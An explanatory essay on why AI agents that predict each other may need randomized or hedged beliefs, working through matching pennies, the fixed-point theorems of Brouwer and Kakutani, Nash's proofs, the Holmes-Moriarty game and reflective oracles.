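# Why mutual prediction between AI agents may require randomized or hedged beliefs

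## What happens when two agents try to predict each other

In mutual prediction, each of two or more agents decides what to do by forecasting what the others will do. It belongs to game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on the choices of others. Forecasting another agent differs from forecasting the weather because the other agent is also forecasting the forecaster. In some games, two agents therefore cannot both make forecasts that are certain and correct. This problem is old in economics, and people who build artificial agents now face it too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google (2025), makes "consistent mutual prediction" a main focus of its theory of agents that learn alongside one another.

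### Matching pennies

In the standard example, a children's game, two players each put down a penny, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. One player, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins show the same face and loses 1 if they differ. The payoffs are reversed for the other player, the mismatcher.

Suppose each player is certain what the other will play and acts on that prediction. The matcher plays the face it expects from the other player, and the mismatcher plays the opposite of the face it expects. The table shows what happens for each of the four possible pairs of predictions.

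| Prediction about the matcher | Prediction about the mismatcher | The matcher then plays | The mismatcher then plays | Which prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | heads | tails | the one about the mismatcher |
| heads | tails | tails | tails | the one about the matcher |
| tails | tails | tails | heads | the one about the mismatcher |
| tails | heads | heads | heads | the one about the matcher |

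In every row, one player's prediction is wrong. Correcting it doesn't help, because if both players revise their predictions to fit what just happened, they move to the next row down, or from the bottom row back to the top.

Now suppose each agent predicts that the other is equally likely to play heads or tails. Whichever face the matcher picks, it has an even chance of winning 1 or losing 1, which averages to 0. The same is true for the mismatcher. Neither has a reason to prefer one face, so each can toss its coin to decide, and if both do, both predictions are correct.

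The matcher's prediction can be correct only if it gives heads and tails equal odds. Suppose it expects the mismatcher to play heads with probability p. Playing heads then earns the matcher 2p − 1 on average, and playing tails earns it 1 − 2p. At p = 0.6, these are 0.2 and −0.2, so the matcher always plays heads. A mismatcher who foresees this always plays tails, so the actual probability of heads is 0, not 0.6.

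A prediction here is a probability distribution over another agent's actions, and a certain prediction puts all the probability on one action. A best response is an action that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, given its prediction of the others. Several actions can tie, as heads and tails do in matching pennies when the prediction is 50/50. A pure strategy is one definite action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. A set of predictions, one about each agent, is consistent if the predictions stay true when every agent acts on them. In matching pennies, the only consistent predictions are 50/50 for both agents, and this is also the only Nash equilibrium.

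*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) begins with the observation that if every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, so two rational players who know their own payoffs can never both know which face the other will show, even with more intelligence or faster hardware.

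### A game where certainty is fine

Two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise each gets 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) calls a game with these payoffs a pure coordination game.

If both drivers are predicted to keep left, both do, and the same is true for right. These certain predictions come true because the drivers act on them. They fail only when they don't match. If one driver expects left and the other expects right, each takes the side it expects the other to take, and both predictions turn out false. A pair of 50/50 predictions is also consistent, but it is worse for the drivers, who block each other half the time and average 0.5 instead of 1.

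The drivers need a way to settle on one of two good predictions, and a traffic law provides it. Tossing coins would only make things worse. So mutual prediction doesn't by itself require randomness, since a driver gets past safely when the other driver foresees their move. Players need to randomize in matching pennies because they lose if their opponent predicts them.

### A simulation that never ends, and a prediction that undoes itself

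*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers the case where the players are computer programs. A theorem of computability theory shows that two programs can have access to each other's source code, so each can try to predict the other by running its code. But if both use this method, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither ever makes a choice.

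This failure doesn't require any conflict between the agents. Two driving programs that each simulate the other before choosing a side of the road would also hang, even though either of two certain predictions would work for them, that both keep left or that both keep right.

Matching pennies has a further trouble, which would remain if the computation took no time at all. Give both players a device that instantly announces the other's move. By the table above, at least one announcement is false once the players act on it. Fallenstein and colleagues strip this down to a single program that asks a device whether it will return 1 or 0, and then returns the opposite. Neither definite answer can be right. The device can escape by answering 1 half the time at random, because the program then really does return 1 half the time. (Devices of this kind, which they call reflective oracles, are the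 basis of one of the proposed solutions.)

Predictions can also undo themselves outside computing. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election forecast that increases support for the underdog and so shifts the vote. The paper argues that the problem gets worse with capability, because the more aggressively a system exploits patterns in other agents' past behaviour, the faster those agents adapt and the patterns disappear. This is an argument about incentives, and the speed will vary between settings, but the mechanism is the same as in the table.

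The endless simulation can be stopped without solving the other problem. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a known fix in which a program, before simulating its opponent, has a small chance, say 1%, of skipping the simulation and playing a fixed action instead. Every chain of simulations then ends, after 99 simulations on average.

Put two such programs into matching pennies, with heads as the fixed action. Write m for the probability that the matcher plays heads and w for the probability that the mismatcher does. Then

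m = 0.01 + 0.99w

w = 0.01 + 0.99(1 − m)

and the solution is m ≈ 0.505 and w ≈ 0.500. The programs finish, and they even land close to the equilibrium. But neither has predicted anything. Each simulation is a fresh run of the opponent's code with fresh random draws, and it agrees with the opponent's actual move only about half the time.

In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote from *Modeling Rational Players*, the economist Ken Binmore (1987) imagined players that are Turing machines (the mathematical model of a computer) and that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine from its description, so it should be able to calculate what the others will do as long as it stays outside the game. Binmore pointed out that it cannot predict its opponents perfectly while also playing against them, because an opponent's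 move then depends on the machine's own move, which depends on the calculation it has not finished. He concluded that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

More computing power doesn't guarantee that two agents can predict each other. Fallenstein and colleagues consider players with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever finish. Such a player can predict ordinary programs, but in general it cannot predict another player that has the same device.

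### Randomized actions and hedged beliefs

"Heads with probability one half" can describe a randomized action or a hedged belief, and much of the disagreement about mutual prediction depends on which is meant. An agent randomizes its action by letting a chance device choose it, so even the agent cannot know the action beforehand. A hedged belief is a prediction that spreads its probability over several actions, whether or not the predicted agent randomizes.

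The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces mixed strategies as deliberate randomizing that keeps a choice unpredictable even to the player who makes it, but notes that this interpretation is controversial. Aumann and Brandenburger instead adopt the view that "players do not randomize". Each player picks a definite action, and the mixture is only the other players' conjecture about it. Even if the matcher settled on heads last week, 50/50 can still be the right belief for the mismatcher, so long as the mismatcher has no way to find out.

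In practice, the two readings differ on that last condition. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot to play against Alice. He can send one that chooses each move with probability one third, or he can secretly pick one of three robots that can each play only one move. In both cases, Alice assigns a probability of one third to each move before the game.

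Suppose she can now inspect the robot and learn its strategy. If it always plays the same move, she wins every time. If it randomizes, she learns only the three probabilities, which don't help her. But if she can also predict its random number generator, she wins every time against the randomizing robot too.

If an agent hedges its belief only because it lacks information, it will no longer have a reason to hedge once it gets that information. Inspection is less likely to remove uncertainty about a randomized action, but the randomness must be private, meaning that other agents cannot see or reproduce the random draws before the agent acts.

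### Why AI agents make the problem sharper

Software agents, unlike human players, might face an opponent who has a working copy of them. Kovarik and colleagues point out that someone can run several copies of an AI, erase its memory, or read its source code, and that a good enough simulation would leave the AI unsure whether it is in the simulation or the real game. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) starts from the same observation and studies games in which one agent can give up some of its payoff to learn what the other will do. Bob's position with his one-move robots seems unusual between humans, but it could be ordinary for a program whose code is available.

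AI agents are also often alike. Meulemans and colleagues mention that several AIs may be instances of one base model, which lets an agent use its model of itself to predict the others. This could help two drivers but may not help players of matching pennies, and *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) offers a result that explains why. In its model, each agent commits in advance to a pattern of moves that repeats forever, and the length of the pattern represents the agent's computing power.

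Suppose two players in matching pennies each repeat a pattern of moves, and both patterns have the same length. Either player could then choose each move to beat the other's corresponding move and win every round. They cannot both win every round, so at least one always wants to change, and no equilibrium exists. If the lengths are n and n + 1, every position in one pattern meets every position in the other equally often, so neither player can match its moves to the other's in this way, and a pattern of roughly half heads is safe. Li and Deng prove that agents of growing and nearly equal power can reach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if their powers always differ slightly, and that exactly equal powers can rule one out. They also show that matching pennies has no equilibrium once agents can pretend to be weaker than they are.

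Li and Deng argue that the fixed patterns represent a language model because its weights do not change while it is in use. This comparison seems too strong to me for current agents, since a model with fixed weights can still react to the moves it has seen so far.

The point about identical agents does not depend on it, though, because two copies can compute the same things about each other.

Even when neither agent can see the other's code, the number of branches to consider grows exponentially with the depth of the regress. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) gives this number as the number of options each party has, multiplied together and raised to the number of levels of "what it thinks I think". Two parties with two options each, reasoning ten levels deep, face 4 to the power of 10, or about a million, branches. Parties negotiating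 in ordinary language have far more than two options each.

Fixed-point theorems guarantee that every finite game has consistent predictions if predictions can be probabilities, but they don't settle what an agent should do. There are five competing views. One is that agents must randomize when they are indifferent between actions. Another is that agents don't need to randomize, and only their beliefs about each other need to be uncertain. A more pessimistic view is that rational agents cannot, in general, learn to predict each other. Some researchers require only that forecasts be calibrated, so that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Others would have agents read each other's code instead of forecasting. These views differ on whether agents ever reach consistent predictions and stay there, how much a predictable agent loses, and what an agent can safely reveal about itself.

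## Why probabilities make consistent predictions exist

### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

The simplest case has one forecaster and a public that reads the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. If the forecaster corrects for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the corrected forecast too, and the corrections may never end.

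Two papers from 1954 reached a more hopeful conclusion. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, studied the price of a commodity, and a paper by Herbert Simon studied election polls. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) reduces Grunberg and Modigliani's model to one equation, p = R(P). Here P is the published forecast, p is the outcome after people read it, and the function R describes their reaction. A forecast is correct if R(P) = P, which means that P is a fixed point of R, an input that the function returns unchanged.

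Suppose some voters switch to whichever candidate is behind. A candidate gets 60% of the vote if the forecast shows an even race, and loses 4 points for every 10 points the forecast gives her above that. If P is her forecast share, her actual share is R(P) = 0.8 − 0.4P. A forecast of 60% produces 56%, and a forecast of 56% produces 57.6%. But a forecast of 4/7, or about 57.1%, produces exactly 4/7.

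A correct forecast exists whenever the reaction R is continuous, meaning that its curve has no jumps. If we plot the vote share R(P) against the forecast P for P from 0 to 1, the forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which outcome equals forecast. Because a vote share must lie between 0 and 1, the curve is on or above the diagonal at P = 0 and on or below it at P = 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal at least once.

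This argument holds even if repeated corrections never converge. If R(P) = 1 − P, a forecast of 60% produces a probability of 40%, and correcting the forecast to 40% produces 60%, so the corrections can alternate forever. A forecast of 50% is still correct, because it produces a probability of 50%.

A correct forecast may not exist if the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. For example, suppose a candidate gets 60% of the vote unless the forecast gives her more than half, in which case her supporters grow complacent and she gets 40%. Every forecast up to 50% is then too low and every forecast above 50% is too high, so no forecast is correct.

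The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that the theorem Simon used for elections "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". For a small electorate he has a point. If one of ten voters abandons a candidate once the forecast passes 55%, she might get 60% of the vote when the forecast is 55% or lower and 50% when it is higher, so no forecast is exactly right. But if ten million voters switch at different points, each switch moves only a ten-millionth of the vote, and some forecast will be within that margin of the result. If we forecast her expected share instead, and each voter's probability of choosing her changes continuously with the forecast, her expected share has no jumps and some forecast is exactly right.

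Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 result doesn't carry over to every reasonable economic model. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied their question in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Brouwer's theorem

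When two agents predict each other, two numbers must be correct at once. In matching pennies, these are the two players' probabilities of heads, and each pair is a point in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. With more actions or more agents, the square becomes a shape in more dimensions, where showing that a curve crosses a line is no longer enough to prove that a consistent prediction exists.

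Brouwer's fixed-point theorem settles whether consistent predictions exist. Every continuous function from a nonempty, compact, convex set in ordinary (Euclidean) space to itself has a fixed point. A set is compact if it is bounded and contains its edges, and convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Each condition is necessary. The function x + 1 moves every point of the number line, which is unbounded. Halving moves every number in the interval from 0 to 1 if the interval excludes 0, the only number it leaves unchanged. A quarter turn moves every point of a ring, which isn't convex because it has a hole.

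The square of predictions passes these tests. The trouble is with the agents' responses, which jump:

| Predicted chance that the other plays heads | The matcher's best chance of heads | The mismatcher's best chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

These responses aren't continuous, and they aren't functions either, because the prediction in the middle row permits many responses. So Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

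### Kakutani's theorem

In 1941 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to maps that assign a set of outputs to each input. A fixed point of such a map is a point that belongs to its own set of outputs. Kakutani's theorem guarantees one under three conditions:

1. The inputs form a nonempty, compact, convex set S in Euclidean space.
2. The map assigns to every point of S a nonempty, convex subset of S.
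3. The map has a closed graph. If a sequence of inputs approaches x, and a sequence of outputs allowed for those inputs approaches y, then y is an allowed output for x.

In the example of the complacent supporters, the outcome is 60% for forecasts below one half and 40% for forecasts above it. At exactly one half, the closed graph condition requires the map to allow both values, because outcomes on either side approach them. Convexity then requires it to allow every value in between. This turns the jump into a vertical segment that crosses the diagonal at 50%.

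In one dimension the proof is short. At the left end of the interval from 0 to 1, every output lies at or to the right of the input, and at the right end every output lies at or to the left. We pick an allowed output for the midpoint. If it lies at or to the right of the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new left end, and otherwise it becomes the new right end. As we keep halving the interval, the two ends close in on a single point x. Because the graph is closed, limits of the outputs at the left ends and at the right ends are allowed outputs for x. The first lies at or above x, and the second at or below it. By convexity, everything between those two outputs is also allowed, including x itself. In higher dimensions the proof divides triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts instead of intervals, but the last two steps, which use the closed graph and convexity, hardly change.

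### Nash's proof

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium. He showed that the theorem's conditions hold for the map from a set of predictions, one about each player, to the set of all best responses to them.

1. **The set of predictions.** A mixed strategy over k actions is a list of k probabilities that add up to 1. With two actions these lists form a line segment, and with three a triangle. Combining one such shape for each player gives a compact set. It is also convex, because averaging two lists of probabilities gives another list of probabilities. With only pure strategies the set would be a handful of separate points.

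2. **Some best response always exists.** A player's expected payoff from a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs from its actions, weighted by their probabilities. An average can't beat the best thing that goes into it. Since there are finitely many actions, one of them has the highest expected payoff, and playing it is a best response.

3. **The best responses form a convex set.** Suppose two strategies both earn the highest possible payoff v. A player who uses one of them with probability t and the other with probability 1 − t earns tv + (1 − t)v, which is v again. So every mixture of best responses is also a best response. Mixing supplies convexity here for the second time.

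4. **The graph is closed.** Take predictions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on that approach P, and strategies Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on that approach Q, where each Qₖ is a best response to Pₖ. Let T be any other strategy. Against Pₖ, Qₖ earns at least as much as T. Expected payoffs are sums of fixed payoffs multiplied by probabilities, so they change continuously as the probabilities change, and the inequality survives in the limit. Against P, therefore, Q earns at least as much as T. Since T was arbitrary, Q is a best response to P.

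By Kakutani's theorem, some set of strategies belongs to its own set of best responses, and this is what a Nash equilibrium is.

The proof shows that the predicted behavior belongs to the set of best responses, but not that the players will choose it. In matching pennies, for example, tossing a fair coin is only one of infinitely many best responses to a 50/50 prediction.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a second proof, which he considered a great improvement, using only Brouwer's theorem. It replaces the jump to a best response with a gradual adjustment. For each action a, let g(a) be the amount by which a player would gain by switching to a, or 0 if switching wouldn't help. Then change the probability s(a) of each action to

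s′(a) = (s(a) + g(a)) / (1 + the sum of all the player's gains).

If both players of matching pennies are predicted to play heads, the matcher is winning and would gain nothing by switching. The mismatcher is losing 1 and could win 1 with tails, a gain of 2. The formula keeps the matcher's prediction at heads and raises the mismatcher's probability of tails from 0 to (0 + 2) / (1 + 2), or two thirds.

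This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some set of strategies unchanged. Such a set must be an equilibrium. Each player uses at least one action that earns no more than the player's average, so that action's gain is 0. If any other action had a positive gain, the denominator would exceed 1 and the zero-gain action's probability would shrink. At a fixed point that probability doesn't shrink, so no action has a positive gain.

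The same paper proves a result that matters for agents that are copies of one another: if a game looks the same from each player's position, it has an equilibrium in which all the players use the same strategy. Nash's adjustment turns identical strategies into identical strategies, so he can apply Brouwer's theorem to those alone. Suppose two identical robots meet at a narrow door, and each gets 1 if exactly one of them goes through and 0 otherwise. In each pure-strategy equilibrium, one robot goes and the other waits, but two copies with the same information have no way to settle which does which. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each goes with probability one half, which gets exactly one robot through the door half the time if their random draws are independent.

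### Taking the conditions away

The proof guarantees equilibria only for agents that satisfy its conditions, and matching pennies shows how easily the guarantee fails without them.

If predictions are restricted to definite actions, the square shrinks to its four corners, which aren't a convex set. These corners are the four rows of the table in the previous section, and none is consistent. The point (1/2, 1/2), where predictions would be consistent, is no longer in the set.

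Suppose the whole square is available again, but each player breaks ties by playing heads. Each player then responds to any prediction by playing one face for certain, so a fixed point would have to be one of the four corners, and all four fail. The graph is no longer closed, because the matcher plays tails when it expects heads with probability 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, but switches to heads at the limit of 0.5. Letting the players choose either face at a tie, but no mixture, would close the graph again. It wouldn't help, because the set of responses at the tie would contain only 0 and 1 and so wouldn't be convex.

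Neither restriction would be a problem for the two drivers on the narrow road, because their situation has two consistent predictions in pure strategies. An agent that always breaks ties the same way may do well until it meets an opponent that gains from predicting its move.

A more promising rule is to toss a fair coin at every tie. This produces a fixed point in matching pennies, but only because that game happens to require 50/50 odds, and other games require different ones.

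### Holmes and Moriarty

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the same Morgenstern who had doubted economic forecasts, analyzed such a game in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which founded the field. They took it from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, hoping to escape to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, has seen him leave and can follow on a special train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Each man must decide where to get off without knowing the other's decision, and Moriarty will kill Holmes if they choose the same station.

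Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces the payoffs that von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned to Moriarty. Holmes's payoffs are the negatives of these.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty gets off at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

As in matching pennies, no pair of certain predictions is consistent, because Moriarty wants to be where Holmes is and Holmes wants to be elsewhere.

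Let q be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty's expected payoff is 100q − 50(1 − q), or 150q − 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, it is 100(1 − q), or 100 − 100q. Holmes will randomize only if the two payoffs are equal, since otherwise he would choose the stop that gives Moriarty less. Setting 150q − 50 = 100 − 100q gives q = 0.6.

Let h be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover. Moriarty earns 100h by going to Dover, and −50h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 150h by getting off at Canterbury. These are equal when h = 0.4.

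So Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 60% and Holmes with probability 40%. They meet at Dover 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4) and at Canterbury another 24% (0.4 × 0.6), so Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time. Holmes reaches the Continent 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and the remaining 36% of the time he escapes at Canterbury but is still in England. These figures all agree with Carter's.

Moriarty's average payoff is 40. He can secure this average whatever Holmes does, and Holmes can keep him from getting more. This number is called the value of the game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, published in 1928, guarantees that every finite two-player game has a value if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Nash points out that for these games, the minimax theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium.

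Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* derives the same probabilities but gives a poor reason for Holmes to use them, which is that he would die 50% of the time if both men tossed fair coins. On these numbers, Holmes would be better off with two fair coins. Moriarty's average payoff would be only 37.5, because Holmes's more frequent escapes to the Continent outweigh the extra risk of death. The problem with fair coins is that the predictions aren't consistent. If Moriarty expects Holmes to toss a fair coin, his average payoff is 50 if he goes to Dover and 25 if he gets off at Canterbury. He will therefore always go to Dover, and Holmes, foreseeing this, will never go there.

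In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train rush past to Dover. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that Arthur Conan Doyle had each man take his more probable action, but that the happy ending was misleading, since Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London. Carter objects that the 48% describes the odds before anyone has chosen, and that once the men have chosen, Holmes is either alive or dead. Carter is right that the ending is compatible with the theory, which gives it a probability of 36%. But it can't be the result of two correct and certain predictions, because if Moriarty had been sure that Holmes would get off at Canterbury, he would have gone there too.

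### Agents that respond gradually

Consistent predictions also exist if agents don't strictly maximize their payoffs. Best responses jump because a tiny difference in payoff can move an agent entirely from one action to another. Suppose instead that an agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. In softmax choice, a common version of this, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff and λ sets how sharply the agent responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 the agent ignores payoffs and chooses at random. As λ grows, its behaviour approaches a best response.

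For any fixed λ, a small change in the prediction makes only a small change in the response, and each prediction has exactly one response. Brouwer's theorem is then enough. Economists call the resulting fixed point a quantal response equilibrium. In matching pennies it is 50/50 for every λ, since neither face has an advantage there. In the Holmes game it moves:

| λ | Moriarty goes to Dover | Holmes goes to Dover |
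|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 42% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |

At λ = 0.01, an advantage of 100 points multiplies the odds of choosing an action by only about 2.7. Holmes then goes to Dover slightly more than half the time, drawn by the chance to escape to the Continent, and Moriarty doesn't exploit this as fully as he could. By λ = 1, their choice probabilities are within a fraction of a percentage point of the Nash equilibrium.

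In this approach, the agent's choice rule sets the exact probability of each action, and the prediction matches those probabilities. This settles how the agent chooses between tied actions, which the proof from Kakutani's theorem leaves open. The drawback is that the agents regularly choose actions they know are worse.

### What existence leaves open

Nash's theorem shows that every finite game has at least one set of consistent predictions if predictions can be probabilities and agents can use any of their best responses. A game may have more than one such set.

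Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same as others. With hermits, a higher forecast leads to a lower outcome, so the reaction curve falls. It can cross the diagonal only once, so the correct forecast is unique. With trackers, the curve rises and may cross several times, as it does for the drivers, who have three consistent pairs of predictions.

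Some of these equilibria are fragile. In one example from Nash's 1951 paper, both players get 1 if both choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing their second action is an equilibrium, since neither can improve on 0 by switching alone. But if either player thinks there is any chance that the other will choose the first action, the first action becomes strictly better. Another example has two pure-strategy equilibria that favour different players. Nash notes that people in empirical tests tended towards one of them, which the existence theorem does not explain.

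A consistent prediction can exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster would need to know the whole reaction function, including how far the public believes forecasts, to calculate a correct public forecast. Perdomo observes that the 1954 papers proved that correct forecasts exist but gave no efficient way to find them. His own paper gives one for forecasters who may randomize and need only be calibrated. For games in general, computing an equilibrium can be very hard.

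Agents already at a fixed point would stay there, but agents that start elsewhere may never reach it. For example, the forecaster who kept switching between 60% and 40% never arrived at the correct forecast of 50%.

### Infinitely many actions

Many agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as a price or a moment to act. A mixed strategy is then a probability distribution over infinitely many points, which in general no finite list of numbers can describe. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extends Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to increasingly close finite-dimensional approximations of the infinite-dimensional set, then shows that the resulting fixed points have a limit point that is a fixed point of the original map. It follows that a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies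 if each player's set of actions is compact and the payoffs are continuous.

Suppose an evader and a pursuer each choose a point on a road one mile long, and the pursuer pays the evader the square of the distance between them. In pure strategies, the pursuer would always move to the evader's point and the evader would always move away. In equilibrium, the evader picks each end of the road with probability 1/2, and the pursuer, who doesn't need to randomize, stands in the middle and pays 1/4.

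An equilibrium may not exist if either of Glicksberg's conditions fails. For example, suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. The set of actions has no upper limit, so whatever distribution one player uses, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time. No equilibrium exists in this game.

In 1957, Sion and Wolfe published a game with compact action sets but discontinuous payoffs. The first player chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the second chooses a number y from the same range. The first player loses 1 if y is larger than x by less than 1/2, draws if y equals x or x + 1/2, and wins 1 otherwise.

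The first player can guarantee an average of at least 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability, and no strategy guarantees more. If the first player puts more than a third of the probability on numbers below 1/2, the second player can choose a number just under 1/2 that beats more than a third of the choices, which keeps the first player's average below 1/3. If the first player puts a third or less on those numbers, the second player can choose 1, which loses only to numbers below 1/2, so the first player's average is at most 1/3.

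The second player can limit the first player's average payoff to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and a similar argument shows that no strategy does better. Since 3/7 is more than 1/3, the game has no value. It also has no equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the first player's average payoff would be the most that the second player's strategy allows, which is at least 3/7. It would also be the least that the first player's strategy allows, which is at most 1/3. No payoff can be both, so even probabilistic predictions can't be consistent in this game.

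## The view that agents must randomize when indifferent

In matching pennies, the agents' predictions of each other are consistent only if each plays heads half the time, although neither has a reason to prefer heads or tails. According to one view, the agents actually choose at random, because no further reasoning could settle the choice.

The view applies only when an agent is indifferent between actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player whose opponent has usually chosen rock. This player would naturally choose paper and has no reason to randomize.

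### The case for chance in the agents' reasoning

Textbook game theory starts from a list of players and assumes that each can use a mixed strategy, which is any probability distribution over actions. Fallenstein and colleagues object to giving players this special status. They argue that players are physical objects, like rocks and clouds, and that an agent should be able to treat its opponent as one more part of its environment.

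Suppose the players and their environment are all programs, and each player has unlimited computing time and knows the full state of the world, including the other's source code. If the programs are deterministic, each player definitely plays either heads or tails, and no pair of definite predictions in matching pennies is consistent. Hedged beliefs don't easily solve this, because the players have nothing left to be uncertain about. They can predict each other correctly only if something in the setup is random.

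Fallenstein and colleagues also discuss a test from decision theory, due to James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. A choice passes if it still looks best to an agent who knows that it is making that choice. Against an accurate predictor, the matcher's decision to play heads is evidence that the mismatcher has foreseen heads and will play tails, so the matcher would now prefer tails. A decision to play tails fails in the same way. A decision to toss a coin passes, because a mismatcher who foresees the toss still doesn't know how the coin will land.

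### A device that answers questions about its own users

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that lets programs predict each other without running each other. A program gives it the code of some program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. M may toss coins, and it may also put questions to the same oracle. For every M that is sure to finish and return 0 or 1, Fallenstein and colleagues impose two conditions:

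1. If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
2. If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random with any odds. Each call produces an independent answer, even if two programs submit the same query.

Let M be the program that queries the oracle on whether M will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. M returns 1 when the oracle answers 0, so M returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

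- If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the first condition would make x equal to 1. But then 1 − x would be 0.
- If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the second condition would make x equal to 0. But then 1 − x would be 1.

So 1 − x must be 1/2, and the oracle must give each answer to this question with probability 1/2. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this is true of every reflective oracle.

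The oracle's answers don't always need even odds. If M asks about a threshold of 0.6 and does the opposite of the answer, the same argument gives 1 − x = 0.6, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.4. M also can't make the oracle inconsistent by asking repeatedly. If M asks about a threshold of 1/2 1,001 times and does the opposite of the majority answer, fair-coin answers are still consistent, because the majority is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

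The oracle's answer is random only when the probability equals the threshold in the query. If another program queries whether the original M returns 1 with probability greater than 0.49, the answer is always yes, and for 0.51 it is always no. A program can therefore find M's probability to any precision by repeatedly querying the midpoint of an interval and keeping the correct half, but it can't confirm that the probability is exactly 1/2.

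The oracle also handles programs that may never finish, such as the two drivers that simulate each other forever. For these, Fallenstein and colleagues change the second condition so that the oracle must answer 0 if M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but it can give either answer for thresholds in between. Because of this freedom and the random answers, programs can't get enough information from reflective oracles to determine in general which programs halt, as Leike and colleagues prove.

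### Choosing an action with one question

An agent can use the oracle to choose its action as well as to predict. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, and measures outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. Let E be a program that simulates the world once with action 1 and once with action 0, which gives two utilities, u₁ and u₀. E then returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2.

On average, this is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, rather than running E itself, and takes the action that matches the answer.

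In an example from Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers 0, so the agent takes action 0 and gets $20. An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

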